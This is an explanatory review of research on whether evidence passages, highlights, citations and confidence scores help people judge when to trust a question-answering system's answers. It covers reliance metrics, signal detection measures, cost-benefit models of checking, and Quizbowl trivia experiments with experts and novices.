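# Whether people can tell when to trust a question-answering system from the evidence and highlights it shows

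## What calibrated trust means and how studies measure it

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. Many of these systems search a large collection of documents for passages related to the question, then extract an answer from those passages or write one based on them. Because some answers are wrong, developers often show something beside the answer that readers can use to check it, such as the source passage, a few highlighted words or a figure for the system's confidence. These additions may help people tell right answers from wrong ones, but they may also just make people more willing to accept any answer.

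In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA*, González, Bansal and colleagues (2020) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, decide whether to accept a system's answers. One question was how many teams are in the National League, one of the two leagues of Major League Baseball. The system answered 30 and showed a sentence from Wikipedia as evidence. That sentence begins "A total of 30 teams play in the National League", then adds the American League, and ends by giving 15 teams for each. Many participants accepted 30 even though the evidence contained the right answer, 15.

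The researchers added no highlights, though about 40% of the usable comments from people who had read longer passages asked for them. In this example, highlights could have either helped or misled readers. Highlighting "teams" and "National League", the words that the question and the sentence share, would draw attention to the half of the sentence with the wrong number, while highlighting "15 teams in each league" would make the error easy to see.

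### What a system can show beside its answer

An evidence passage is text from a source, shown to support an answer, like the sentence about the two leagues. A citation points to the source, for instance by the title of the Wikipedia article or a numbered link, and may include a quotation. Perceived support is the reader's judgement about whether the source backs the answer. It can be mistaken. For example, anyone who stopped reading halfway through the baseball sentence would have thought it supported 30.

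A written explanation is text the system generates to argue for or explain its answer, and it may not appear in any source. For example, a system could write that, according to Wikipedia, the National League has 30 teams, which reads smoothly but misreports the article. A confidence score is the system's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right, which was 60 percent for the baseball question.

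Highlights come in three kinds, which can look similar on screen. A keyword highlight marks words that the question and the evidence share, or words that led to the system's answer. A support highlight marks the sentences or facts that bear on whether the answer is right. An uncertainty highlight colours text by how confident the system is in it, so a "30" with low confidence might appear in orange.

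### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what a person does with an answer. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) takes this distinction from older research on automation and illustrates it with a bank adviser. A customer may distrust the adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option available, or trust the adviser in general but turn down one particular recommendation. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone and reliance as acting on their advice.

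People's ratings of how much they rely on a system are loosely related to how often they follow its advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the two correlated at 0.425, which accounts for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who made more use of the underlying evidence rated their reliance lower.

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the chance that a particular answer is right. How much trust someone should have before relying on an answer depends on the stakes. González and colleagues paid workers 15 cents for accepting a right answer, deducted 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, and paid nothing for a rejection, so accepting earned money on average whenever the answer was more likely right than wrong. For a question about a drug dose, a sensible person would want much better odds and could reject an answer they thought was probably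 correct.

A rise in trust alone is not evidence of calibration. If a display makes readers more comfortable with every answer by the same amount, those who couldn't tell good answers from bad ones still can't, and they now accept more of both. Even if their average trust moved closer to the system's actual accuracy, they might be no better at spotting errors. A trust rating given at the end of a session also can't show how trust varied from answer to answer, because it is a single number for the whole system. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and reached a similar conclusion, that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

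Overreliance means accepting wrong answers, and underreliance means rejecting right ones. Accepting 30 for the National League is overreliance. If the system had returned 15, rejecting it would have been underreliance. These labels depend on whether the answer was right, which is a little unfair to the person. Someone who accepts answers with a nine-in-ten chance of being right is behaving sensibly, but about one in ten of those acceptances will still count as overreliance.

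Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object that the usual definition combines two failings. A person may follow the system too often or too seldom, or may follow it about as often as they should but on the wrong occasions. To separate these, they imagine an ideal decision-maker who follows the system exactly as often as the real person does but picks the best occasions. The loss from poor discrimination is how much worse the real person does than this ideal. The loss from misjudged reliance is how much the ideal decision-maker would gain if they could also choose how often to follow the system. The two failings need different remedies, because telling people how accurate the system is may correct how often they follow it but will not show them which answer is wrong.

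### Acceptance rates and discrimination

The simplest useful design shows each participant a mixture of right and wrong answers and counts acceptances separately for each. González and colleagues gave every worker 40 questions, with half the system's answers right. Call the acceptance rate for right answers H (for "hit") and the acceptance rate for wrong answers F (for "false alarm"). Underreliance is then 1 − H, and overreliance is F. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were correct, is

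accuracy = p × H + (1 − p) × (1 − F),

where p is the system accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. With p at one half, a worker who accepts everything scores 50%, and so does a worker who rejects everything or flips a coin. System accuracy can change which display looks best on this measure, so a single accuracy figure does not travel well between studies.

Researchers use signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out faint signals from noise, to measure a person's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones separately from their general readiness to accept answers. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people watching for a system's mistakes. In the model, each answer, together with whatever is shown beside it, gives the reader an impression of how likely it is to be right. Impressions of wrong answers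 follow a bell curve centered on 0, and impressions of right answers follow an equally wide bell curve centered on a higher point, d′. The reader accepts any answer whose impression is above some threshold t.

Let z turn a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. In this model z(F) = −t and z(H) = d′ − t. Subtracting removes the threshold:

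d′ = z(H) − z(F).

This is the usual measure of discrimination. It is 0 when a person accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and it grows as the two bell curves move apart. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures the threshold. It is negative for people inclined to accept answers and positive for people inclined to reject them. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use it to restate calibration, describing overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes and reflexive suspicion as one too strict. A participant who accepts all 20 right answers has H = 1, and z(1) is infinite. The standard correction, which they also give, adds a half to the count of acceptances and one to the number of answers, which makes H 20.5/21, or about 0.98.

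Here is an invented example, with half the system's answers right.

| | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 0.80 | 0.60 | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Display A | 0.90 | 0.75 | 57.5% | 0.61 | −0.98 |
| Display B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

In an example with 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, display A leads people to accept ten more of the right answers and fifteen more of the wrong ones. Their discrimination, or ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, barely changes. If readers with no display lowered their threshold until they accepted 90% of right answers, the model predicts they would accept about 76% of wrong answers, nearly the same as with display A. With display B, people accept just as many right answers but twenty fewer wrong ones, so accuracy rises and d′ nearly doubles.

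Counting only acceptances would make the useless display A look like a success and the helpful display B look like a failure. People accept 70% of all answers with no display, 82.5% with display A and 60% with display B.

Real experiments have found results similar to display A. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when a written explanation came with them. Much of the increase came from following wrong predictions, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations also made people follow advice more, and the increase did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The overall share of appropriate decisions still rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* warns against interpreting this gain as better discrimination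 between right and wrong advice.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured the threshold directly. Their 290 participants judged whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Those who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to declare a theme present than those who worked unaided, but the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′. A "hit" in this study means finding a theme rather than accepting a right answer, so the result is related to display A but is not an instance of it.

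### What people would have answered anyway

Acceptance rates cannot separate persuasion from agreement. A baseball fan who knows that the National League has 15 teams will accept 15 whatever the system puts beside it. Schemmer and colleagues therefore have people answer first, then see the advice, then give a final answer, and they count only the cases in which the advice could have made a difference:

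- Relative AI reliance is the share of a person's wrong first answers that they change to correct advice, out of all the cases where they began wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that they keep, out of all the cases where they began right and the advice was wrong.

A person who could perfectly tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice would score 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Always accepting the AI's answer maximizes the first, and never changing one's own answer maximizes the second, so neither measure means much without the other. The two can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance.

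Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people judging whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with half the advice wrong. One group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the system. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was 71.9% without highlights and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Trust ratings were almost identical, at 4.45 and 4.40 on a seven-point scale.

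The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. That seems too generous, because participants without highlights mostly kept their first answers whether the advice was right or wrong. They gave up 28% of their right first answers when the advice was wrong and 30% of their wrong first answers when it was right. With highlights, the two figures were 31% and 39%, so participants may have become somewhat better at telling right advice from wrong, having shown very little sign of this without highlights.

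In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions before and after seeing a system's cited answer. Physicians switched to the system's answer in 64.3% of cases where they had been wrong and it was right, and in 35.4% of cases where they had been right and it was wrong. They were more likely to switch when the advice was correct, but it is still concerning that wrong advice led them to give up a right answer about a third of the time.

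Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 asked participants for a first answer, but only ten reported relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance. The most common measure was still plain accuracy, reported in 16. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions and found that people who disagreed with a system adopted its correct advice only 34% of the time and resisted its wrong advice 80% of the time. Some of that reluctance may come from having just committed to an answer. The procedure suits studies of physicians, who would form a diagnosis anyway. But someone who asks a search engine how many teams are in the National League usually has no first answer to defend, so the acceptance rates H and F describe that person's behavior more closely.

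## When theory predicts that displayed evidence will help

Many people accepted the answer 30 even though the sentence about the National League contained everything they needed to reject it. They may have found it hard to check the answer against the evidence, thought checking wasn't worth the effort, or felt reassured by seeing a sentence from Wikipedia without reading to the end. Researchers have developed each explanation into an account of when evidence helps. The accounts overlap, and more than one can apply to the same reader.

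### Evidence as a means of checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the system's answer. The paper counts highlights and extracted text as explanations. It sets a demanding standard of success, called complementary performance, which requires the person and the system together to do better than either would alone.

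They illustrate the argument with a maze. A system answers whether there is a way through, and a person who sees only "yes" must either solve the maze or trust the answer without checking it. If the system also draws its path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Finding a path may take a long search, but checking one is quick. However, a path that crosses a wall shows only that this route fails, and another might exist. If the question is which of three exits has the shortest route, one drawn route is not enough to check the answer, because the person still has to find the routes to the other two.

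Factual question answering is one of the few ordinary tasks where Fok and Weld expect highlights to work. If a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source stating this is enough to confirm it. They contrast this with a system that wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects. The review does contain that praise, but it ends by calling the film terrible, so the highlighted words cannot show whether the classification is right.

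A passage must also contain the facts the reader needs to judge the answer. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, found that when a passage lacked a necessary fact, people still accepted 89% of right answers and 61% of wrong ones.

Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 combinations of study and task. In 21, the explanations did not enable verification and there was no complementary performance, meaning that people and system together did not outperform either alone. In five, including the experiment by González and colleagues, the explanations enabled verification and there was complementary performance. In the other three, there was complementary performance without verification, but it also occurred when people saw only the system's recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations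 enabled verification after the results were public. Since they also say that verifiability is a matter of degree, it would be easy to find it wherever an explanation had worked.

Some cases don't fit the argument well. A confidence score gives the reader nothing to check, but it can help separate right answers from wrong ones if the system is right more often when its confidence is high. A poor explanation can also be informative. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treated logical fallacies as a sign that the advice was unreliable. Fok and Weld allow for this, but point out that bad reasoning can still lead to a right answer.

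Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that an ideal reasoner learns nothing new from an explanation that a system computes from its prediction and facts the reasoner already has. Explanations help real people by pointing out information they would otherwise have missed, and can do so without revealing the right answer. The proof applies less well to an evidence passage, which often contains information that is new to the reader.

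They also reanalysed an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the system raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights don't help people verify an answer, so this result counts against the view that explanations can raise accuracy only through verification. But Fok and Weld class the original experiment among those where the system was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their accuracy. Such a gain comes from deference and falls short of complementary performance.

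### When checking is worth the effort

A reader who can check an answer may still have good reason not to. Suppose the reader gains G by accepting a right answer, loses L by accepting a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses by rejecting an answer. If the system's accuracy is p, a reader who accepts every answer gains pG − (1 − p)L per answer on average.

Now suppose the reader checks first, at a cost in effort of c. The check catches a wrong answer with probability d and mistakenly rejects a right one with probability f. The average becomes p(1 − f)G − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c. Subtracting the value of accepting everything shows that checking pays when

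(1 − p)dL − pfG > c.

The left side is the losses the check avoids minus the gains it loses by rejecting right answers. If a check catches 70% of errors and never rejects a right answer, with L = 1 and c = 0.1, then at an accuracy of 0.80 it avoids an expected loss of 0.14, which is more than c. At 0.90 it avoids only 0.07, which is less than c. Checking is no longer worthwhile once accuracy, p, exceeds about 0.86.

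A display can move this point. Halving the effort raises it to about 0.93, while improving the check so that it catches 90% of errors raises it to only 0.89. If the check also rejects 5% of right answers, and G is 1, the point falls to 0.80. (All this assumes that the reader would otherwise accept the answer. When the system is so poor that rejecting everything is better, a check is useful for rescuing right answers instead.)

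The inequality implies that a more accurate system can lead the reader to accept more errors. At an accuracy of 0.85, the reader in this example checks the answers and accepts 4.5 wrong ones in every 100. At 0.87, checking is no longer worthwhile, so the reader stops and accepts all 13 wrong answers, nearly three times as many.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model workers who decide whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check its work. They find similar abrupt switches, where tiny differences in workers' ability to spot errors can lead to very different behaviour. In their model a worker who catches an error must redo the task, so the value of checking also depends on how good the worker is at the task. Fok and Weld illustrate this with two people who can always tell whether a system is right, when it is right only 10% of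 the time. Using the system raises one person's accuracy from 80% to 82% and the other's from 50% to 55%.

The jump in accepted errors depends on assuming that a check is all or nothing. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) instead models people who choose how long to check, and assumes that the chance of missing an error falls exponentially with time. Let κ be the average time it takes to find an error, R the time it takes to repair one, and C the loss from missing one, all in minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only when the error rate is above κ/(C − R). Above that rate, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of all outputs accepted with an undetected error stays at κ/(C − R). With κ at 5, R at 10 and C at 600, this is about 0.85%. A more accurate system therefore saves checking time but does not reduce missed errors until it is good enough to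 leave unchecked. Finding errors faster does reduce missed errors, which is a strong argument for displays that help readers do so.

### Testing the costs with mazes

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) used five studies with 731 participants to test whether people respond to these costs and benefits. People chose which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze, and the path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

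The first study varied the size of the maze. The second compared drawn paths with written directions such as "left, up, right", which take more effort to follow. The fourth varied the bonus for a correct answer. The estimates below are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points, and a positive number means less overreliance.

| Change | Maze size | Reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
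|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a drawn path | 10 × 10 | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a drawn path | 25 × 25 | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Adding a drawn path | 50 × 50 | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Drawn path instead of written directions | 25 × 25 | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Drawn path instead of written directions | 50 × 50 | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | 50 × 50 | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

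Drawn paths clearly reduced overreliance only in the largest mazes, which took the most work to solve alone. Accuracy also rose in those mazes, so people were not simply rejecting more suggestions. Written directions did no better than showing no path. In the fifth study, people gave up more pay to see a drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones. They also gave up more pay for a drawn path than for written directions.

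The third study made errors as obvious as possible by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. This is a useful limiting case, but a real system that could detect its mistakes well enough to mark them this way could avoid making them.

The same researchers had earlier begun two studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, which are much closer to ordinary question answering. They highlighted the system's answer in either one paragraph or five. They saw no large effect, stopped early and did not report the results. They think this is because even five paragraphs are easy to skim. Among people given five paragraphs and no highlights, 7 of 17 in one study and 17 of 57 in the other described skimming, scanning or searching. The explanation is plausible, though they arrived at it afterwards. Another possibility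 is that highlighting the system's answer shows where the words are but not whether they answer the question, so nothing visibly marks a wrong answer as wrong.

### Evidence as a cue

Evidence can also influence people who never read it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) summarises research on web credibility, which found that people fall back on rules of thumb when evaluating a source takes effort. One such rule might be that an answer with sources is a careful one. A link or a highlighted phrase would then make the answer look sound whatever the text says.

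Biswas and Lin distinguish language that suggests evidence, such as "According to the agency's official notice", from evidence a reader can inspect, such as a link to the notice. Of 368,644 chatbot responses, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other authority, while 1.33% contained a written web address. The saved conversations may be missing some links, but the gap is large.

If the mere presence of a source raises people's trust, an irrelevant source should raise it too. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that citations raised trust even when they came at random from other people's questions.

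Readers can reasonably rely on the presence of a source if right answers have one more often than wrong answers do. Suppose a system shows a source with 90% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones. Seeing a source then doubles the odds that an answer is right. If the system's accuracy is 0.80, the odds rise from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of 0.89. In the earlier example, checking was worthwhile at 0.80 but not at 0.89, so a reader who sees a source has good reason not to open it. But if the system attaches a source to every answer, the presence of a source doesn't help readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers who still find it reassuring will skip checks that would have been worthwhile.

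*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to check from cues that make it look more authoritative or complete. The same citation can have either effect, depending on whether the reader follows it.

### Faithful displays and useful displays

A display is faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its answer, and useful if it helps the reader judge whether the answer is right. If a system took 30 from the opening words of the baseball sentence, highlighting those words would be faithful but would lead the reader into the same mistake.

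Fok and Weld argue that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness to the model's reasoning matters less than whether it helps someone verify the answer. Printing every weight in a large statistical model would be faithful but useless for checking an answer. Conversely, people often reach an answer by intuition and construct a justification afterwards. The justification misdescribes how they reached the answer, but someone else can still use it to check whether the answer is right.

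Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish between correct and faithful citations. For example, a language model may answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a document that states this. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but unfaithful because the model did not use the document to produce the answer. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

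For someone asking about Berlin, this hardly matters. Wallat and colleagues are more worried about fields such as law and medicine, where readers may struggle to check complex documents and would want to know that the system used them. Knowing this would offer some reassurance, though a system can use a document and still misinterpret it. Also, if a system produces an answer first and then searches for support, it will choose passages because they match the answer, so the match is weaker evidence than it appears.

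*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring a justification's usefulness by whether it helps people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Improving justifications on this measure required outside information suited to the subject, which suggests that a system cannot make its justifications more useful just by describing its own reasoning better.

### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

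A single comparison of acceptance rates rarely separates these accounts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The explanations may have been no use for checking, or too tiresome to check, or people may have glanced at them and felt reassured. Experiments could distinguish these possibilities by changing one thing at a time:

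- **Swap the evidence for an irrelevant passage.** If people accept as many right and wrong answers as before, they are responding to the presence of evidence. People who check should notice the swap and become more doubtful.
- **Make everyone read the evidence before deciding.** If they then reject more wrong answers and still accept the right ones, the evidence was good enough and the obstacle was effort or inattention. If nothing changes, the evidence probably does not let these readers check the answer.
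- **Raise the reward for correct decisions.** If people are weighing costs and benefits, they should accept fewer wrong answers, but only where checking can reveal the error.
- **Tell people the system's accuracy, and vary it.** If checking depends on its expected payoff, people should check less as accuracy rises, and accept more of the wrong answers even when the evidence beside them is identical. Verifiability alone gives no reason to expect this, because the evidence is just as easy to check.

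## Trivia experiments with highlights, evidence and ranked guesses

In *What can AI do for me?*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2019) randomly switched displays on and off, while keeping the system behind them the same, to find out which ones changed people's answers. They used Quizbowl, a trivia competition popular with students. Half their players were trivia enthusiasts and half were novices from Mechanical Turk, so the experiment also bears on whether one display suits both experts and novices.

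### How the game and the displays worked

Each Quizbowl question is a series of clues to one answer. Players hear or read it word by word, with the obscure clues first and the easy ones last, and they can buzz at any moment to interrupt and answer. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 5. A player whose answer is right with probability p gains 10p − 5(1 − p) points on average by buzzing, which is positive whenever p is above one third. Waiting for another clue makes the player more likely to be right, but an opponent may buzz first.

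The computer teammate was a search engine that used the clues revealed so far as its query. It compared them with Wikipedia pages and old Quizbowl questions, giving rare words more weight than common ones, and took the answer attached to the best match as its top guess. It searched again every four words, so its guesses changed as the clues came in.

Players could see up to three displays. One listed the system's ten best guesses, each with a score. The scores measured how well documents matched the question and were not probabilities, though a wide gap between the top two usually meant the system was confident. In one example, Congo River scored 0.1987, well ahead of the Zambezi at 0.1121. Another display showed evidence from the documents behind the top guess, as short snippets. The third, keyword highlighting, marked the words that the snippets and the question shared. When the evidence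 was switched off, players saw highlights only in the question.

The highlights faithfully showed how the system reached its guess, because it guessed by matching words. Feng and Boyd-Graber chose a simple system partly for this reason, since highlights for a neural network can only approximate how it reached its answer.

Each of the three displays could be on or off, giving eight combinations, including one with no display. For every question, the software picked a combination at random for each player, favouring those the player had seen least. Because the same people played with different displays, differences in skill between players were less likely to be mistaken for effects of the displays.

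### What helped experts and what helped novices

The researchers gathered 160 questions that the Quizbowl community had not seen. After dropping players who answered very few, they had 30 experts who gave 1,983 answers and 30 novices who gave 600. Seven experts played all 160 questions, while most novices stopped at the required 20. The novices played alone, while the experts competed against each other in real time, often with different displays.

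Feng and Boyd-Graber then fitted a regression model to predict whether an answer would be right. Its inputs were the player, the question, the combination of displays and how much of the question the player had seen before buzzing. For experts it also included the number of opponents and the accuracy of the best one. The coefficient for each combination estimates how much that combination helped, after accounting for the other inputs.

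Highlights helped experts most, and evidence helped novices most. Experts gained more from having highlights and evidence together than the sum of the two separate effects. Novices did not, which Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest may be due to information overload. They also suspect that experts are better at using evidence, because experts know when they can safely look away from the question and can tell whether a snippet is relevant.

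In the regression, showing novices ranked guesses and evidence together had a less positive effect than the sum of their separate effects. This does not show that novices would have done better with neither. Overload is one possible explanation. Another is repetition, since the evidence panel already showed the top guess above the snippets, and a novice who could read "Congo River" there learned little from seeing it again at the top of a list.

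The displays are harder to compare because evidence and ranked guesses showed players the system's answer, while highlights alone only hinted at which clues mattered. A hint may be enough for an expert who half remembers the answer, but it's of little use to a novice who has never heard of it. Evidence helped novices more than ranked guesses did, even though both revealed the answer, so the snippets probably helped in some way beyond revealing it.

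The novice results are also much less certain than the expert ones. The 600 novice answers were spread over eight combinations, or about 75 per combination, and the same model had to estimate the skill of 30 players and the difficulty of up to 160 questions.

### Two snippets, one convincing and one not

One question described an essay written after its author refused to pay a poll tax that supported the Mexican-American War. The answer is *Civil Disobedience*. The system retrieved a passage about how Thoreau refused to pay his poll tax because he opposed the war and slavery, and spent a night in jail. It highlighted "refused", "poll tax" and "Mexican-American War" in both the question and the passage. Three experts who saw this evidence answered correctly before the halfway point of the question. Among experts who didn't see it, the earliest correct answer came 72% of the way through.

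Here the keyword highlights also worked as support highlights, because the shared words were the facts that identified the author. A player could quickly confirm the match.

Another question asked for a man whose book first appeared with a preface, *Ad Lectorem*, by Andreas Osiander. The system correctly guessed Copernicus. According to its snippet, the preface to Copernicus's book "was not actually by him". This supports the guess, since the question also attributes the preface to someone else. But three experts who saw the snippet and its highlights rejected Copernicus and gave other answers, all before the halfway point.

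Feng and Boyd-Graber blame the "not", which has nothing to do with whether Copernicus is the answer but makes the snippet look like a denial. The highlights picked out "Ad Lectorem", "preface" and "book", and did nothing to explain the word that seemed to contradict them. This is underreliance by people who knew the game well. (Nobody asked the three players why they rejected the guess, so the diagnosis is a plausible reading rather than a finding.)

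### Whether the novices trusted the system too much

Novices buzzed much later than experts without the displays, but with them they buzzed at about the same point, though less accurately. Experts did not buzz significantly earlier with the displays, but they got more answers right early in the question. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that novices trusted the computer too much and that experts were better at ignoring its bad suggestions.

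Players may well have relied too much on the system, but the experiment doesn't measure this directly. The regression predicts whether the player's final answer was right and leaves out whether the player accepted the system's guess. Showing overreliance would require separate acceptance rates for right and wrong guesses.

Buzzing earlier is not a mistake in itself either. A novice who would otherwise have no idea of the answer until the last clue can buzz with the system's guess. If that guess has an even chance of being right, buzzing gains 2.5 points on average. The novices' early buzzing looks worse because they had no opponents, so they would have lost no points by waiting for easier clues. But Mechanical Turk pays by the task, and people who want to finish quickly may buzz early without trusting the computer very much.

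The regression also controls for when players buzzed, although the displays changed when they buzzed. Suppose evidence leads novices to answer halfway through a question instead of near the end, and they make more errors as a result. Because the regression compares answers given at the same point, those errors can be attributed to the early buzz, and the evidence can still appear to help. A display can therefore have a positive coefficient even if it lowers accuracy overall.

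Feng and Boyd-Graber also did not measure what players looked at. Random assignment can show that a display changed the results, but not whether players read the snippets or merely felt reassured by them. Position may also matter, because highlights appeared inside the question, where players were already looking, while the evidence appeared below it. The researchers suggest using an eye tracker to measure how much attention each display received.

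Some of the difference in how experts and novices used the displays could come from the setting rather than their knowledge. Experts played for fun and prizes against live opponents, while novices did paid work alone.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* gives some support to the worry about overreliance. In that study, explanations by example lowered relative self-reliance, even though they seemed to make the system's predictions easier to interpret. The snippets in the trivia experiment are a kind of explanation by example, because they came from documents similar to the question. The safest conclusion from the trivia experiment is that the displays changed novices' buzzing times more than experts', but did not make novices as accurate as experts who buzzed at the same point.

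### Choosing displays for each player

If experts and novices benefit from different displays, a system might do better by choosing what to show each person. Guo and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues that tested a simple rule for choosing the display. On questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, the system sometimes explained its best answer and sometimes its best two. Neither this adaptive display nor the fixed ones produced an observable improvement over no explanation.

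In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) had a model learn which displays to show each player from that player's results. They used Quizbowl again, with a newer system built on BERT, an early language model. The system's best guess was always visible, so the effect of seeing the evidence was no longer mixed with the effect of seeing the answer. Besides evidence, highlights and a list of alternatives, they added a display called Autopilot, which turned the guess red to recommend buzzing when the confidence scores of the top two guesses were more than 0.05 apart. Autopilot showed players whether the guess was probably right, which they had to work out for themselves from the 2019 displays.

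The model, which they call a selector, chose among 20 combinations at the start of each question. It predicted how well the player would do with each one, using the player's record so far, the system's confidence, the amount of highlighted text and the content of the question. It then faced a familiar dilemma. Always showing the combination that looks best wastes the chance to discover a better one, but experimenting too much gives players poor help. The selector used a standard method for this trade-off, which picks the option with the highest value of

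predicted score + bonus for uncertainty.

The bonus shrinks as the selector gathers results, so it experiments less over time.

The score was "expected wins", which gives more credit for earlier correct answers because they are more likely to beat an opponent. A correct answer is worth 0.3 halfway through a question and 0.05 at the end. This makes sense for a race, but it can reward less accurate answers. A player who answers halfway with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.12 on average, more than twice the 0.05 for waiting until the end and being certain. Players can therefore score higher without getting better at telling right guesses from wrong ones.

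Twenty crowdworkers answered 60 questions each, and 20 experts played a live tournament of 144 questions. The researchers compared the selector with showing everything, showing only Autopilot, and choosing a combination at random. Some crowdworkers saw only the guess. In another condition, the computer followed its own Autopilot without a human.

Experts did best with the selector, beating both the version that showed everything and the computer playing alone. The selector helped crowdworkers less. When they saw only the guess, they scored far below the computer. With the selector, they scored about as well as the computer, but only slightly better than when they saw everything. With 20 people divided among five conditions, a difference that small could easily come from one or two good players.

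Crowdworkers and experts who saw only Autopilot both scored below the computer, although they could have matched it by following its every recommendation. Feng and Boyd-Graber take this as evidence that people were not following blindly. The result also fits poorly with the idea that novices simply trust computers too much, because these crowdworkers would have scored higher by following the advice more closely.

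The selector's choices partly confirm the 2019 results. By the end of the expert tournament, it showed question highlights most often, then evidence, then alternatives, which matches the order of usefulness found in 2019. It took about 60 questions to settle on this order. At first it favoured the list of alternatives, perhaps because players found the list easiest to understand. Crowdworkers played only 60 questions in total, so their selectors may have had too little time to learn anything useful.

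It is less clear whether personal tailoring produced the gain, because no condition showed everyone the same well-chosen subset, such as question highlights and evidence without the alternatives. Showing everything may have done worse simply because it cluttered the screen, in which case giving everyone the same simpler display would have helped as much as tailoring it to each person. The researchers point out that the selector's lead over showing everything grew during play, but they plotted running totals, and the gap between running totals grows even when the advantage on each question stays constant.

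### Later work with language models

No later experiment with language models appears to have repeated the contrast between experts and novices when displays were randomised, or the gain from a selector that learns which evidence and highlights to show. Three studies come close to repeating either finding.

In *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023) used the same family of learning methods to decide when each person should see a language model's answer. Fifty people answered 60 exam-style questions on mathematics, biology, computer science and American foreign policy. People with a personalised policy did better than those working alone, but no better than those who always saw the model's answer, and on average about as well as those given a single policy learned from others. There was little to personalise because most participants did better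 with the model's answer on most topics.

In a separate task with pictures of animals, the personal selectors beat every alternative, including the shared policy. Bhatt and colleagues had corrupted the pictures so that each kind of help failed on certain animals, which guaranteed that the right choice would vary. The two tasks suggest that choosing displays for each user is useful only when different people or questions need different help. Trivia might meet that condition, but the 2022 experiment lacks the comparison needed to confirm it.

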